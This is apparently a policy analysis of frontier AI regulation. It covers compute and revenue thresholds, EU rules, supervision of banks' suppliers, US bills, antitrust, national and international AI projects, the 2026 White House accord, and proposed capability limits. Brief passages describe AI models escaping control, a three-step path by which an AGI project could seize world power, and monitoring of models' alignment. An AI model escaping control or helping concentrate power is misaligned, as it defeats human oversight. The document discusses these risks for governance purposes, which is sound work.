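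The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out the two thresholds in SB 53. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Counting affiliates prevents a rich parent company from avoiding the heavier duties by putting its model in a small subsidiary.

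The RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, places some duties on every frontier developer and others only on large ones. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new frontier model, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also tell the state about risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, and pay the costs of the office that oversees them. That office is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks.

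Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire independent auditors every year, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. The audits begin in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

These laws address only some of the ways a large firm can do harm. The statutory definitions (Counsel Stack reproduces California's) limit catastrophic risk to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaped control. An outage at an AI supplier that stopped thousands of hospitals from billing would not qualify. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government,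 so it would not cover a president who used AI to gain power by legal means.

### How European law counts capability and reach

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Their developers must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model qualifies mainly by matching the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, but the developer can try to show otherwise.

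The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold case by case, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* notes. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including test results, the number of users and whether the model can act autonomously. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. A model could therefore be designated partly because it is widely used, although the number of users does not trigger the duties automatically.

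The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines, uses only the number of users to decide which services face its strictest rules. Those rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, once the European Commission designates them. Their owners must assess risks to society each year, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, and the Commission began considering whether to designate it.

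Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that some of the risk comes from the organisation rather than its products, and would instead use a company's spending on AI research to decide whether the rules apply. They suggest $1 billion a year as a possible threshold. Spending measures size, but they chose it because a company that spends that much is probably near the frontier.

| Rule | Capability | Reach | Size |
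|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Not counted | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| EU AI Act | Comparable to the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | One of several factors, with a presumption at 10,000 business users | Not counted |
| EU Digital Services Act | Not counted | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Not counted |
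| Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal | Only indirectly | Not counted | $1 billion a year on AI research |

### Testing the triggers on hard cases

Four invented companies show where the rules differ. In each case the company operates in all the places concerned.

| Company | State laws | EU AI Act | Digital Services Act | $1 billion research trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $20 million in revenue and a dangerous model that used 2 × 10²⁶ operations | Lighter duties only | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
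| Retailer with $100 billion in revenue and a small model that predicts clothing sales | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if its online marketplace has enough users | Covered only if it spends enough on AI |
| Rich laboratory with a very strong model that used 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Model not covered | Covered | Covered only if it runs a platform or search engine with enough users | Covered |
| Start-up with a very strong model that used 5 × 10²⁴ operations | Not covered | Covered only if the Commission designates the model | Not covered | Not covered |

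If one holder of a dangerous model can harm everyone, exempting a small firm that has one is the worst failure of a size-based rule. New York would require the start-up in the top row to report an incident, but not to have a plan for preventing one. The research trigger would not cover the start-up at all, a gap that Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge.

The state laws are less likely to cover a large firm whose model is harmless, because they count revenue only if the firm has also trained a frontier model. Rules based on user numbers cover large but harmless firms more often. The fashion retailer Zalando challenged its designation under the Digital Services Act, which covers only the part of its website that shows information from outside sellers. Zalando argued that far fewer than its 83 million monthly users saw that information, but an EU court rejected the challenge in September 2025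 because the company could not show which users had seen it. A legislator might still reasonably accept covering several ordinary companies by mistake to avoid missing one dangerous firm, because the mistake costs each company some money, while missing the dangerous firm could lead to deaths.

Strong models trained with relatively little computing power already exist. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released that year used under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic could still be a large frontier developer because of another model, but the safety framework and model reports required by the state laws apply only to models above the 10²⁶ threshold. If Anthropic counted operations as the statutes do, it could have released several of the world's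 strongest models without having to report on them to California. The EU's lower threshold would cover any that used more than 10²⁵ operations.

### Why a fixed computing threshold goes out of date

Two trends make the computing threshold less accurate. Better training methods let developers build a model of a given ability with fewer operations, so dangerous models may fall below it. Cheaper chips let more companies pass it, including some whose models are well behind the frontier by then.

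If training became three times as efficient each year, then after three years a model just below the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would be as capable as one that used 27 times as many at the start. The law would still exempt it. The rate is illustrative, but any steady improvement would let the law exempt increasingly capable models.

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) cites a projection that the cost of training a model with 10²⁶ operations could fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado reports that Epoch AI expects roughly 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. She adds that developers can also use distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. New York's original law covered distilled models, but the March 2026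 amendments removed that coverage.

Legislators keep using computing power because a developer can estimate it before training starts, while nobody knows a model's capabilities until it exists. Under California's law, officials should prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early and that outsiders can verify. Computing power is simple and can be applied early, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law?* stated that no current model met the 10²⁶ threshold, although Maldonado reports that xAI's Grok 3 passed it in February 2025. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. Revenue is easier to check because companies keep audited accounts, but it measures commercial success, which may come years after a dangerous capability.

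The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law as hardware and training methods improve. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust who was covered, but legislators removed that power to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

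Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and keep it current. This would catch efficient models more reliably. But developers would learn whether a model was covered only after testing it, and they might have a reason to test it less thoroughly. A combined trigger would reduce both problems by requiring developers to test models above a computing-power threshold and basing any further duties on the results. Officials would still need the authority to designate models that used little computing power, as the Commission can.

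### Supervising suppliers that banks depend on

Financial regulators have gone furthest in treating others' dependence on a company as a reason to regulate it. Banks rely on a few technology suppliers, and a bank cannot easily inspect a cloud company much larger than itself.

Under a 2023 British law, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury considers how important the services are, and how many and what kinds of financial firms use them. The Bank of England and two other regulators then supervise the services the supplier provides to financial firms. The supplier must identify what those services depend on, test how it would cope with severe disruption, report serious incidents and assess itself every year. The rules took effect in January 2025, but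 a year later the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and a parliamentary committee criticised the delay.

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, regulators apply a similar test, which also covers how hard a supplier would be to replace. In November 2025 they published a first list of 19 critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google also develops frontier AI models, but it was listed for its cloud services. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list.

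Supervising a cloud company gives regulators only an indirect view of the AI models that banks use through it. Suppose a bank uses Claude on Amazon's computers. Regulators can examine whether Amazon keeps the service running and has a plan for an outage. But if an update made Claude misjudge loan applications, Amazon could at most switch the bank to another version, and only Anthropic could repair the model. As banks use AI for more of their work, the test of dependence could cover model developers without any change to the law, because it has no threshold for computing power or revenue.

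The penalties are modest for companies of this size. European regulators can fine a supplier that refuses to cooperate up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day of delay, for up to six months, or at most about half a percent of a year's revenue. As a last resort, authorities can make banks stop using the supplier, and Britain's regulators have a similar power. But cutting off a supplier that banks cannot replace would cause the disruption the rules are meant to prevent, so the threat is least credible against the suppliers banks depend on most, as it is with banks that are too big to fail.

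Supervision of this kind addresses the danger of shared dependence better than the state AI laws do. Supervisors could require suppliers to release updates in stages, which would have limited the CrowdStrike failure, or to keep separate backup systems, which Change Healthcare lacked. The main limit is that this supervision covers only one industry. Hospitals, airlines and electricity companies may depend just as heavily on the same suppliers, but financial regulators have no mandate to protect them.

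### Three bills in the American Congress

No federal law yet imposes similar duties on frontier developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares three proposals as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

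| Bill | Main sponsors | Who would test models | Main difference | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Revised version released in November |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Covers internal use and the pace of research | Discussion draft |

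The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating the company itself. Evaluators would test models before the developer used them internally, so a firm could not avoid testing by keeping its best system off the market. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require human oversight of its research. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

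The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, though victims could recover no more than the developer could pay. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Moonshot needed about five months to match Mythos 5 at hacking, so several generations of models could appear before the main rules applied.

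Celeste Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three bills. Another Republican, Jay Obernolte, introduced the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, but he has not formally joined the revised version. Any bill that Congress does not pass before the current session ends on 3 January 2027 will expire. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control, and President Trump could still veto it.

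All three bills would let states keep their own stronger laws. An earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, would instead have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The White House is pursuing audits without legislation. Its task force on superintelligence has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

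### Do such rules protect the largest firms?

Many compliance costs barely change with a company's size. If lawyers, tests and audits cost $10 million a year, they take up 2 percent of revenue at a company that brings in $500 million but 0.02 percent at one that brings in $50 billion. Critics therefore object that costly rules entrench the largest firms, which can afford them, and so increase concentration.

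Experience with European privacy law gives the objection some support. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. Within a week, the websites' use of outside technology suppliers fell by 15 percent. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, with Google and Facebook gaining share. The overall change disappeared by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

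That law applied to suppliers of every size. Defenders of the AI laws reply that high thresholds spare small companies, which could then compete with rivals that carry heavier duties. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes SB 53 as designed to avoid burdening smaller companies and less capable systems. Brookings estimates that it covers about five to eight companies. While considering the bill, legislators also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which exempted some mid-sized developers from the heavier duties.

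A threshold protects small rivals only until they grow. A company that reaches $500 million in revenue may face new costs just as it begins to challenge the leaders, and some may prefer to stay below that level. A 2016 study by Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found that unusually many French firms stopped just short of 50 employees, the point at which labour rules became stricter. A frontier developer is less likely to turn down revenue, but it could easily plan a training run of 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations to stay under a threshold of 10²⁶. Phasing duties in over several years after a company crosses either threshold would weaken the incentive to stay below it.

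New York's maximum fines are also a smaller share of revenue for larger firms. A fine cannot exceed $1 million for a first violation or $3 million for a later one. A $3 million fine is 0.6 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.006 percent for one that earns $50 billion. The EU AI Act avoids this by allowing fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue on developers of general-purpose models.

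Large companies may influence the rules to their benefit, but they do not always ask for heavier ones. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in 2026 that was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and he argues that it could forestall stronger regulation later. In California, legislators trying to satisfy opponents raised SB 53's threshold and dropped its independent audits. Dropping the audits directly helped the largest developers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, discloses that Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal for a $1 billion research trigger, has since joined OpenAI. His proposal would cover OpenAI, so he has an interest in how heavy the duties are.

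The objection is weak against the state laws, which mainly require large developers to publish information that most of them already produced voluntarily. It is stronger against licensing. If approval takes three months, an established developer can keep selling its previous model while it waits, but a newcomer with only one model earns nothing from it until then. A regulator that knows the established firms well may also take longer to judge an unfamiliar design. The MONITOR Act would therefore need deadlines for decisions, and perhaps public money for newcomers' tests, to avoid favouring companies already in the market.

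Exempting small firms protects competition, but it reduces safety if a small firm's model could help someone build a biological weapon. In that case, the exemption should depend on how much each duty costs as well as on the firm's size. Anyone who holds such a model can reasonably be asked to test it for weapons knowledge, protect its weights and report incidents, and a government could pay for a start-up's tests. Resident evaluators and detailed plans for a long outage cost more and mainly benefit the people who depend on the company, so they make sense only for a firm that has very capable systems or many people depending on it.

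## Policies that change how many organisations hold the technology

Governments can influence how many independent organisations develop AI, whereas frontier AI laws and bank-style supervision only change how companies must behave. Competition policy tries to keep rivals in the market, while a national or international project would combine their work. Companies can also stay separate but agree to act alike on one matter, such as how fast to develop AI.

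### Why AI markets tend to concentrate

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, gave an early account of why a few companies might dominate. Training a leading model costs a great deal, but serving one more customer costs little. For example, if training costs $2 billion, the model is out of date after a year, and each customer costs $20 a year to serve, one firm with 200 million customers must charge each of them $30 a year to cover its costs. If five firms split those customers equally and each trained its own model, they would have to charge $70.

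A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. Vipra and Korinek thought the market for the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly, partly because chips, data and talent are scarce and being first brings advantages. They expected intense competition in the market for less capable models.

Safety work also costs less per customer when there are fewer firms. A $100 million testing programme costs the single firm 50 cents per customer and each of the five firms $2.50. With fewer firms, each could therefore afford more testing, though nothing would make them spend the savings on it.

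Three years later, three developers lead the frontier, and OpenAI's share of language-model services has fallen by almost half. Vipra and Korinek thought a small group like this was possible. One likely reason no monopoly has formed is that models go out of date so quickly that a large training budget gives a developer a lead of only a few months.

They recommended keeping the market contestable, meaning that newcomers can enter if the leaders overcharge or perform badly, and regulating the leading developers somewhat like public utilities. They also recognised that concentration can both harm and help safety, because widespread use of one model creates shared weaknesses, while a firm with fewer rivals has less reason to rush.

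### Mergers and partnerships

Blocking a merger between two developers preserves a second system that may keep working when the first fails. It also preserves a rival that can expose the other's mistakes, and leaves one more company competing to develop the technology first.

Important AI deals have often joined companies at different levels of the supply chain. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to stop Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, from buying Arm, whose processor designs Nvidia's competitors also use. Nvidia gave up the purchase in February 2022.

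Partnerships are harder to regulate because neither company buys the other. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic. An FTC staff report in January 2025 warned that such deals could make it harder for AI developers to switch cloud providers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers. In March 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but did not control it.

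Strict limits on cloud companies' investments in AI developers could leave fewer independent developers. Anthropic and OpenAI needed enormous sums to compete with Google, and cloud companies provided much of the money. A regulator could instead allow the investments but forbid terms that give the investor exclusive rights or a say in the developer's decisions.

### Separating cloud, chip and model businesses

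A company that owns both a cloud service and a model can favour its own model over those of its cloud customers. Vipra and Korinek feared that AI developers would also extend their power into the businesses that use their models. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into Meta's policy of barring rival AI chatbots from WhatsApp, where Meta offers its own.

Separating cloud businesses from model businesses would make it harder for one company to cut off its competitors. It would do little to reduce racing between developers or users' dependence on the same few systems, because the number of models and clouds would stay the same. It might also make failures harder to fix. If a bank uses one company's model through another company's cloud, each supplier may blame the other, whereas a company that supplies both has to repair the fault wherever it arose.

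American courts have been reluctant to break up companies. In September 2025 a federal judge who had found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. He instead banned Google from making exclusive distribution contracts, including for its Gemini AI app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. One of his reasons was that AI chatbots had begun to threaten Google's search business. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

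### Making it easier to switch

In July 2025 an inquiry by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that fewer than 1 percent of British cloud customers changed provider each year. It recommended that the CMA investigate whether to apply special rules to Amazon and Microsoft. The European Commission opened similar investigations into both companies' cloud services that November. From 12 January 2027, the EU's Data Act will ban cloud providers from charging customers to switch.

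Easier switching weakens a supplier's market power and helps customers during an outage, but only if the other suppliers have spare capacity. If one of three equal suppliers fails, each of the other two needs 50 percent more capacity to take on its customers. With ten equal suppliers, each of the other nine needs only 11 percent more. A right to switch is therefore least useful in the most concentrated markets, especially when chips are scarce.

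Making it easier for customers to switch suppliers could also intensify the race between developers to release models. If customers can move to the best model within a day, a developer that delays a release for testing loses them sooner. A regulator could reduce this effect by focusing on emergency transfers, for instance by requiring firms that supply hospitals to keep a tested connection to a competitor.

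### What a break-up would do to a model

A court that splits an oil company can give each successor some of the refineries. An AI developer is different because copying a model costs almost nothing. If ten successors each kept the full model, total capability would be ten times as large. The earlier formula for a break-up that changes total capability, gᵃ × n^(1 − a), then gives

10ᵃ × 10^(1 − a) = 10

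Expected harm from the model's capability would be ten times as large whatever the value of a, because there would be ten holders, each as dangerous as the original. The benefits of a break-up would come later, from dividing the customers and chips among the successors. A failure at one successor would affect fewer people, and each would have less computing power for its next model.

A court breaking up a firm could avoid creating extra copies of its most dangerous model by giving the model to one successor and the cloud or consumer business to another. Each successor would still have fewer assets than the original firm to pay for the damage from a disaster.

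### What a crash would do

The number of developers could also fall without a regulator's decision. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) that a market crash like those that hit the railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the financial panic of 1893, companies that owned about a quarter of American track went bankrupt, and J. P. Morgan and other financiers combined many of them into larger systems.

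Google and Meta can pay for AI out of advertising profits, while a developer that depends on investors may run out of money if they lose confidence. The failing-firm defence in American competition law could then make a takeover easier, because it allows a merger that would normally be illegal if the company is about to fail and no available buyer would harm competition less. Swiss officials faced a similar choice when Credit Suisse was failing, and its takeover by UBS created one very large bank.

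Blocking every purchase of a failing developer could also be dangerous. The developer might go bankrupt, and its creditors would want to sell its most valuable assets, which might include the weights of a model that it had restricted to approved users. Regulators could require developers to have a plan, like those for large banks, that sets out who would guard the weights, who could buy them and how customers would keep their service.

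### One national project

The argument for a national project is that developers working together would have no domestic rival to beat and could share safety discoveries. Inspectors would have one organisation to watch, and fewer copies of the strongest models would need guarding.

However, the combined project would be a more valuable target, since one theft could expose everything. A flawed safety method would affect all the country's frontier systems. The government might also both own and inspect the project, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear weapons. If the project caused a disaster, taxpayers would probably bear the cost.

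The greatest objection concerns control. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government:

1. The project's leaders decide whose instructions its AI follows.
2. AGI quickly improves itself and becomes superintelligence.
3. The project gains such a large advantage that other countries can no longer resist it.

According to the note, this is possible but would require very fast and concentrated progress. The note argues that a private company is the least likely to reach the last step, because its own government could take it over first. It still favours a government-led project, since company boards were not designed to exercise political power and a hurried takeover might leave other countries out. A national project would lack the outside check that a government provides over a company, so the case for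 government leadership depends heavily on who else shares control.

Companies can cooperate to some extent without merging. In December 2025 the US Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organisations for its Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science. insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025) lists OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia among them. The companies remain competitors, so the programme doesn't end the race between them or put one person in charge of their models.

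### An international project

Forethought proposes an AI project run by several democratic governments under temporary rules that they would have to renegotiate after some years. It cites Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that began under interim arrangements. Countries outside the project would receive large benefits and assurances about their sovereignty, to discourage them from stealing the model, cutting corners on safety or attacking.

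Sharing control of a project among several governments makes misuse less likely if several of them must agree to it. Suppose each of five governments independently has a 10 percent chance of wanting to use the project to seize power. If each has one vote and a majority must agree, the chance that enough of them want to is 0.9 percent. But if one government has more than half of the votes, the chance is 10 percent, because that government can decide alone.

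Forethought proposes weighting votes in an international project by country, partly to make the project acceptable to the United States, but this could let one country control it. If the members were the G7 countries and votes followed economic output, the United States alone would have a majority. Requiring several governments to consent to important decisions would prevent the United States from making them alone, but it would also let a few governments block useful work.

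Votes in a joint AI project matter less if one member can seize its computers. The 1946 plan for nuclear energy addressed a similar risk by proposing to spread plants among countries. An AI project could do the same with its data centres, but it would also have to prevent any host from copying the complete model.

The United States would have to change its position first. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) records that the head of the American delegation rejected global governance of AI in February 2026. A project without China would also fail to end the most important international race, and might speed it up if China feared being shut out.

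### Public computing power

Governments can buy computing power for researchers without taking over development. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened fully in 2025, has about 5,400 Nvidia processors. xAI had around 200,000 in its main cluster that year, so a public machine of this size can't support a serious competitor to the leading developers.

Public computing facilities can support people who check the developers' work, which makes secrecy harder and leaves the public less dependent on what companies choose to publish. A facility large enough to train a frontier model would offer more independence, but it would add another holder of dangerous capability and perhaps another competitor in developing it. Officials can limit that danger by reserving the machines for testing and defence, and by checking what each user trains.

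### The White House accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, together with leaders of five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and of the chip designer Nvidia. Its subtitle is *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers of control:

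1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and ensures that they do not break into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the work.

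Top tech firms have signed an accord to "self-police" AI development, which makes each company responsible for its own technology. The accord is voluntary and leaves open whether "to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump told reporters that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon.

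Because the accord sets no penalties, any enforcement would have to come from existing law. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump named the Justice Department, FBI and CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but left out the FTC. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might still penalise a signatory that advertised an audit it had never commissioned.

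The outside audit could be the most useful layer, but the accord lets companies choose their auditors, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Federal News Network's commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) calls for rules that would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. The writer would benefit from such rules, but letting companies choose their auditors does create a conflict of interest. A public body could reduce it by assigning auditors and publishing their findings.

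Common standards create a smaller risk of their own. If all the companies use the same tests, they will all miss any danger that the tests don't detect. The standards would be safer if they set a minimum and left each company to add different tests.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the White House AI accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That summary is accurate about speed, which the accord does not restrict. Others feared that the accord would favour established companies. According to Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, a coalition of 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to pass AI safety rules without shielding the leading companies from competition.

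### Limits on how capable models may become

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

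Their suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability the model gave to each word or piece of a word that actually came next, then

perplexity = e raised to the average of −ln p

A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower scores mean better prediction. Developers can calculate perplexity with little compute, before they know what a model can do in practice.

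Four days later Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. A model could then become much better at hacking or research while staying within the limit.

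Comparing companies is also difficult, because they would have to test their models on the same text, and a developer that obtained the text in advance could train on it. An outside body could keep the test passages secret and replace them regularly. Kaplan's stronger objection would remain, so a workable agreement would probably also need tests of dangerous abilities.

A limit on AI capability would apply only to the developers who accepted it. If the leaders stopped at the limit for a year, the open-weight developers close behind them could reach the same level within months and publish their models. If nobody went beyond the limit, the race would slow and the leaders' advantage would shrink, but many more people would have capabilities just below the limit.

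### When cooperation for safety looks like a cartel

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

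Subscribers have an economic reason to be suspicious of an agreement between developers to slow down. Suppose three developers each spend an extra $10 billion a year to release models faster, but none gains customers because the others do the same. If they agree to slow down, each saves $10 billion a year while customers wait longer for better products, whether the executives fear a catastrophe or only want the money.

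Safety agreements and cartels are also both easier to keep when they have few members who can watch one another and punish cheating. Gan observes that a developer that secretly speeds up under a common rule still improves its chance of winning. The monitoring that would catch it could also help companies enforce an agreement on prices. Trump said the accord's signatories are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), which could describe a safety agreement or a cartel.

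American courts automatically condemn agreements among competitors to fix prices or divide customers. They judge many other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Gan notes that the Justice Department applies this approach to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting. He thinks agreements on safety or the pace of research deserve different treatment from agreements on prices or output, though his model does not show that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

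An agreement among developers to slow down could be ruled illegal even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court did not accept the argument that competition itself was unsafe and left that judgement to Congress. Developers could more easily defend an agreement to run the same safety tests than one to delay all new models.

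European cases show that officials can tell helpful cooperation between companies from harmful cooperation. In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission allowed washing-machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, because the lower electricity use and pollution outweighed the loss of choice. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on reducing diesel emissions further than the law required, although the companies had the technology to do so.

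For AI, the agreement's details would matter more than its stated purpose. Companies can tell one another about a new attack on their models without revealing prices or release dates, and they can send more sensitive information to an outside body. A limit looks less like a cartel if independent experts set it, if it ends once developers meet published safety conditions, and if each company can be more careful than the agreement requires. Regulators could also watch prices and profits for signs that the companies were using the agreement for another purpose.

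A government can avoid much of the antitrust problem by imposing the limit itself, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Companies may also lobby jointly for such a law. Making similar public statements does not prove that they secretly agreed, which is an obstacle for the subscribers' lawsuit. But according to Duball, Trump continues to oppose federal AI legislation, which is why a waiver appeals to some developers.

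*AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered the group's question in November opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be enough to let companies share information about attacks or agree on tests. A binding limit on capability is riskier for companies because private plaintiffs could still sue over it, so it would probably need a law.

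### How the policies compare

The entries below are judgements based mostly on reasoning, since no government has tried most of these policies on frontier AI.

| Policy | Shared dependence | Racing | Spread of dangerous capability | Leaders' power over others | Losses nobody can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking mergers of developers | Reduces it if their models fail differently | May worsen it | May worsen it | Reduces it | Unclear |
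| Separating cloud, chip and model businesses | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Reduces it | May worsen them |
| Easier switching | Reduces harm from outages | May worsen it | Little effect | Reduces it | Little effect |
| Breaking up a developer | Reduces it if the successors' systems differ | May worsen it | Worsens it if each successor keeps the model | Reduces it | May worsen them |
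| One national project | Worsens it | Ends it at home, may worsen it abroad | Reduces it unless someone steals the model | Worsens it | Moves them to taxpayers |
| International project | Worsens it | Reduces it most if the main rivals join | Reduces it unless someone steals the model | Depends on votes and who holds the computers | Moves them to taxpayers |
| Public computing power for testing | Little effect | Little effect | May worsen it slightly | Reduces it through outside scrutiny | Little effect |
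| Voluntary audits, as in the accord | Fewer faults, but possible shared blind spots | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Common limit on capability | Little effect | Reduces it among those bound | Lets outsiders catch up to the limit | Reduces the leaders' advantage | May reduce the largest losses |
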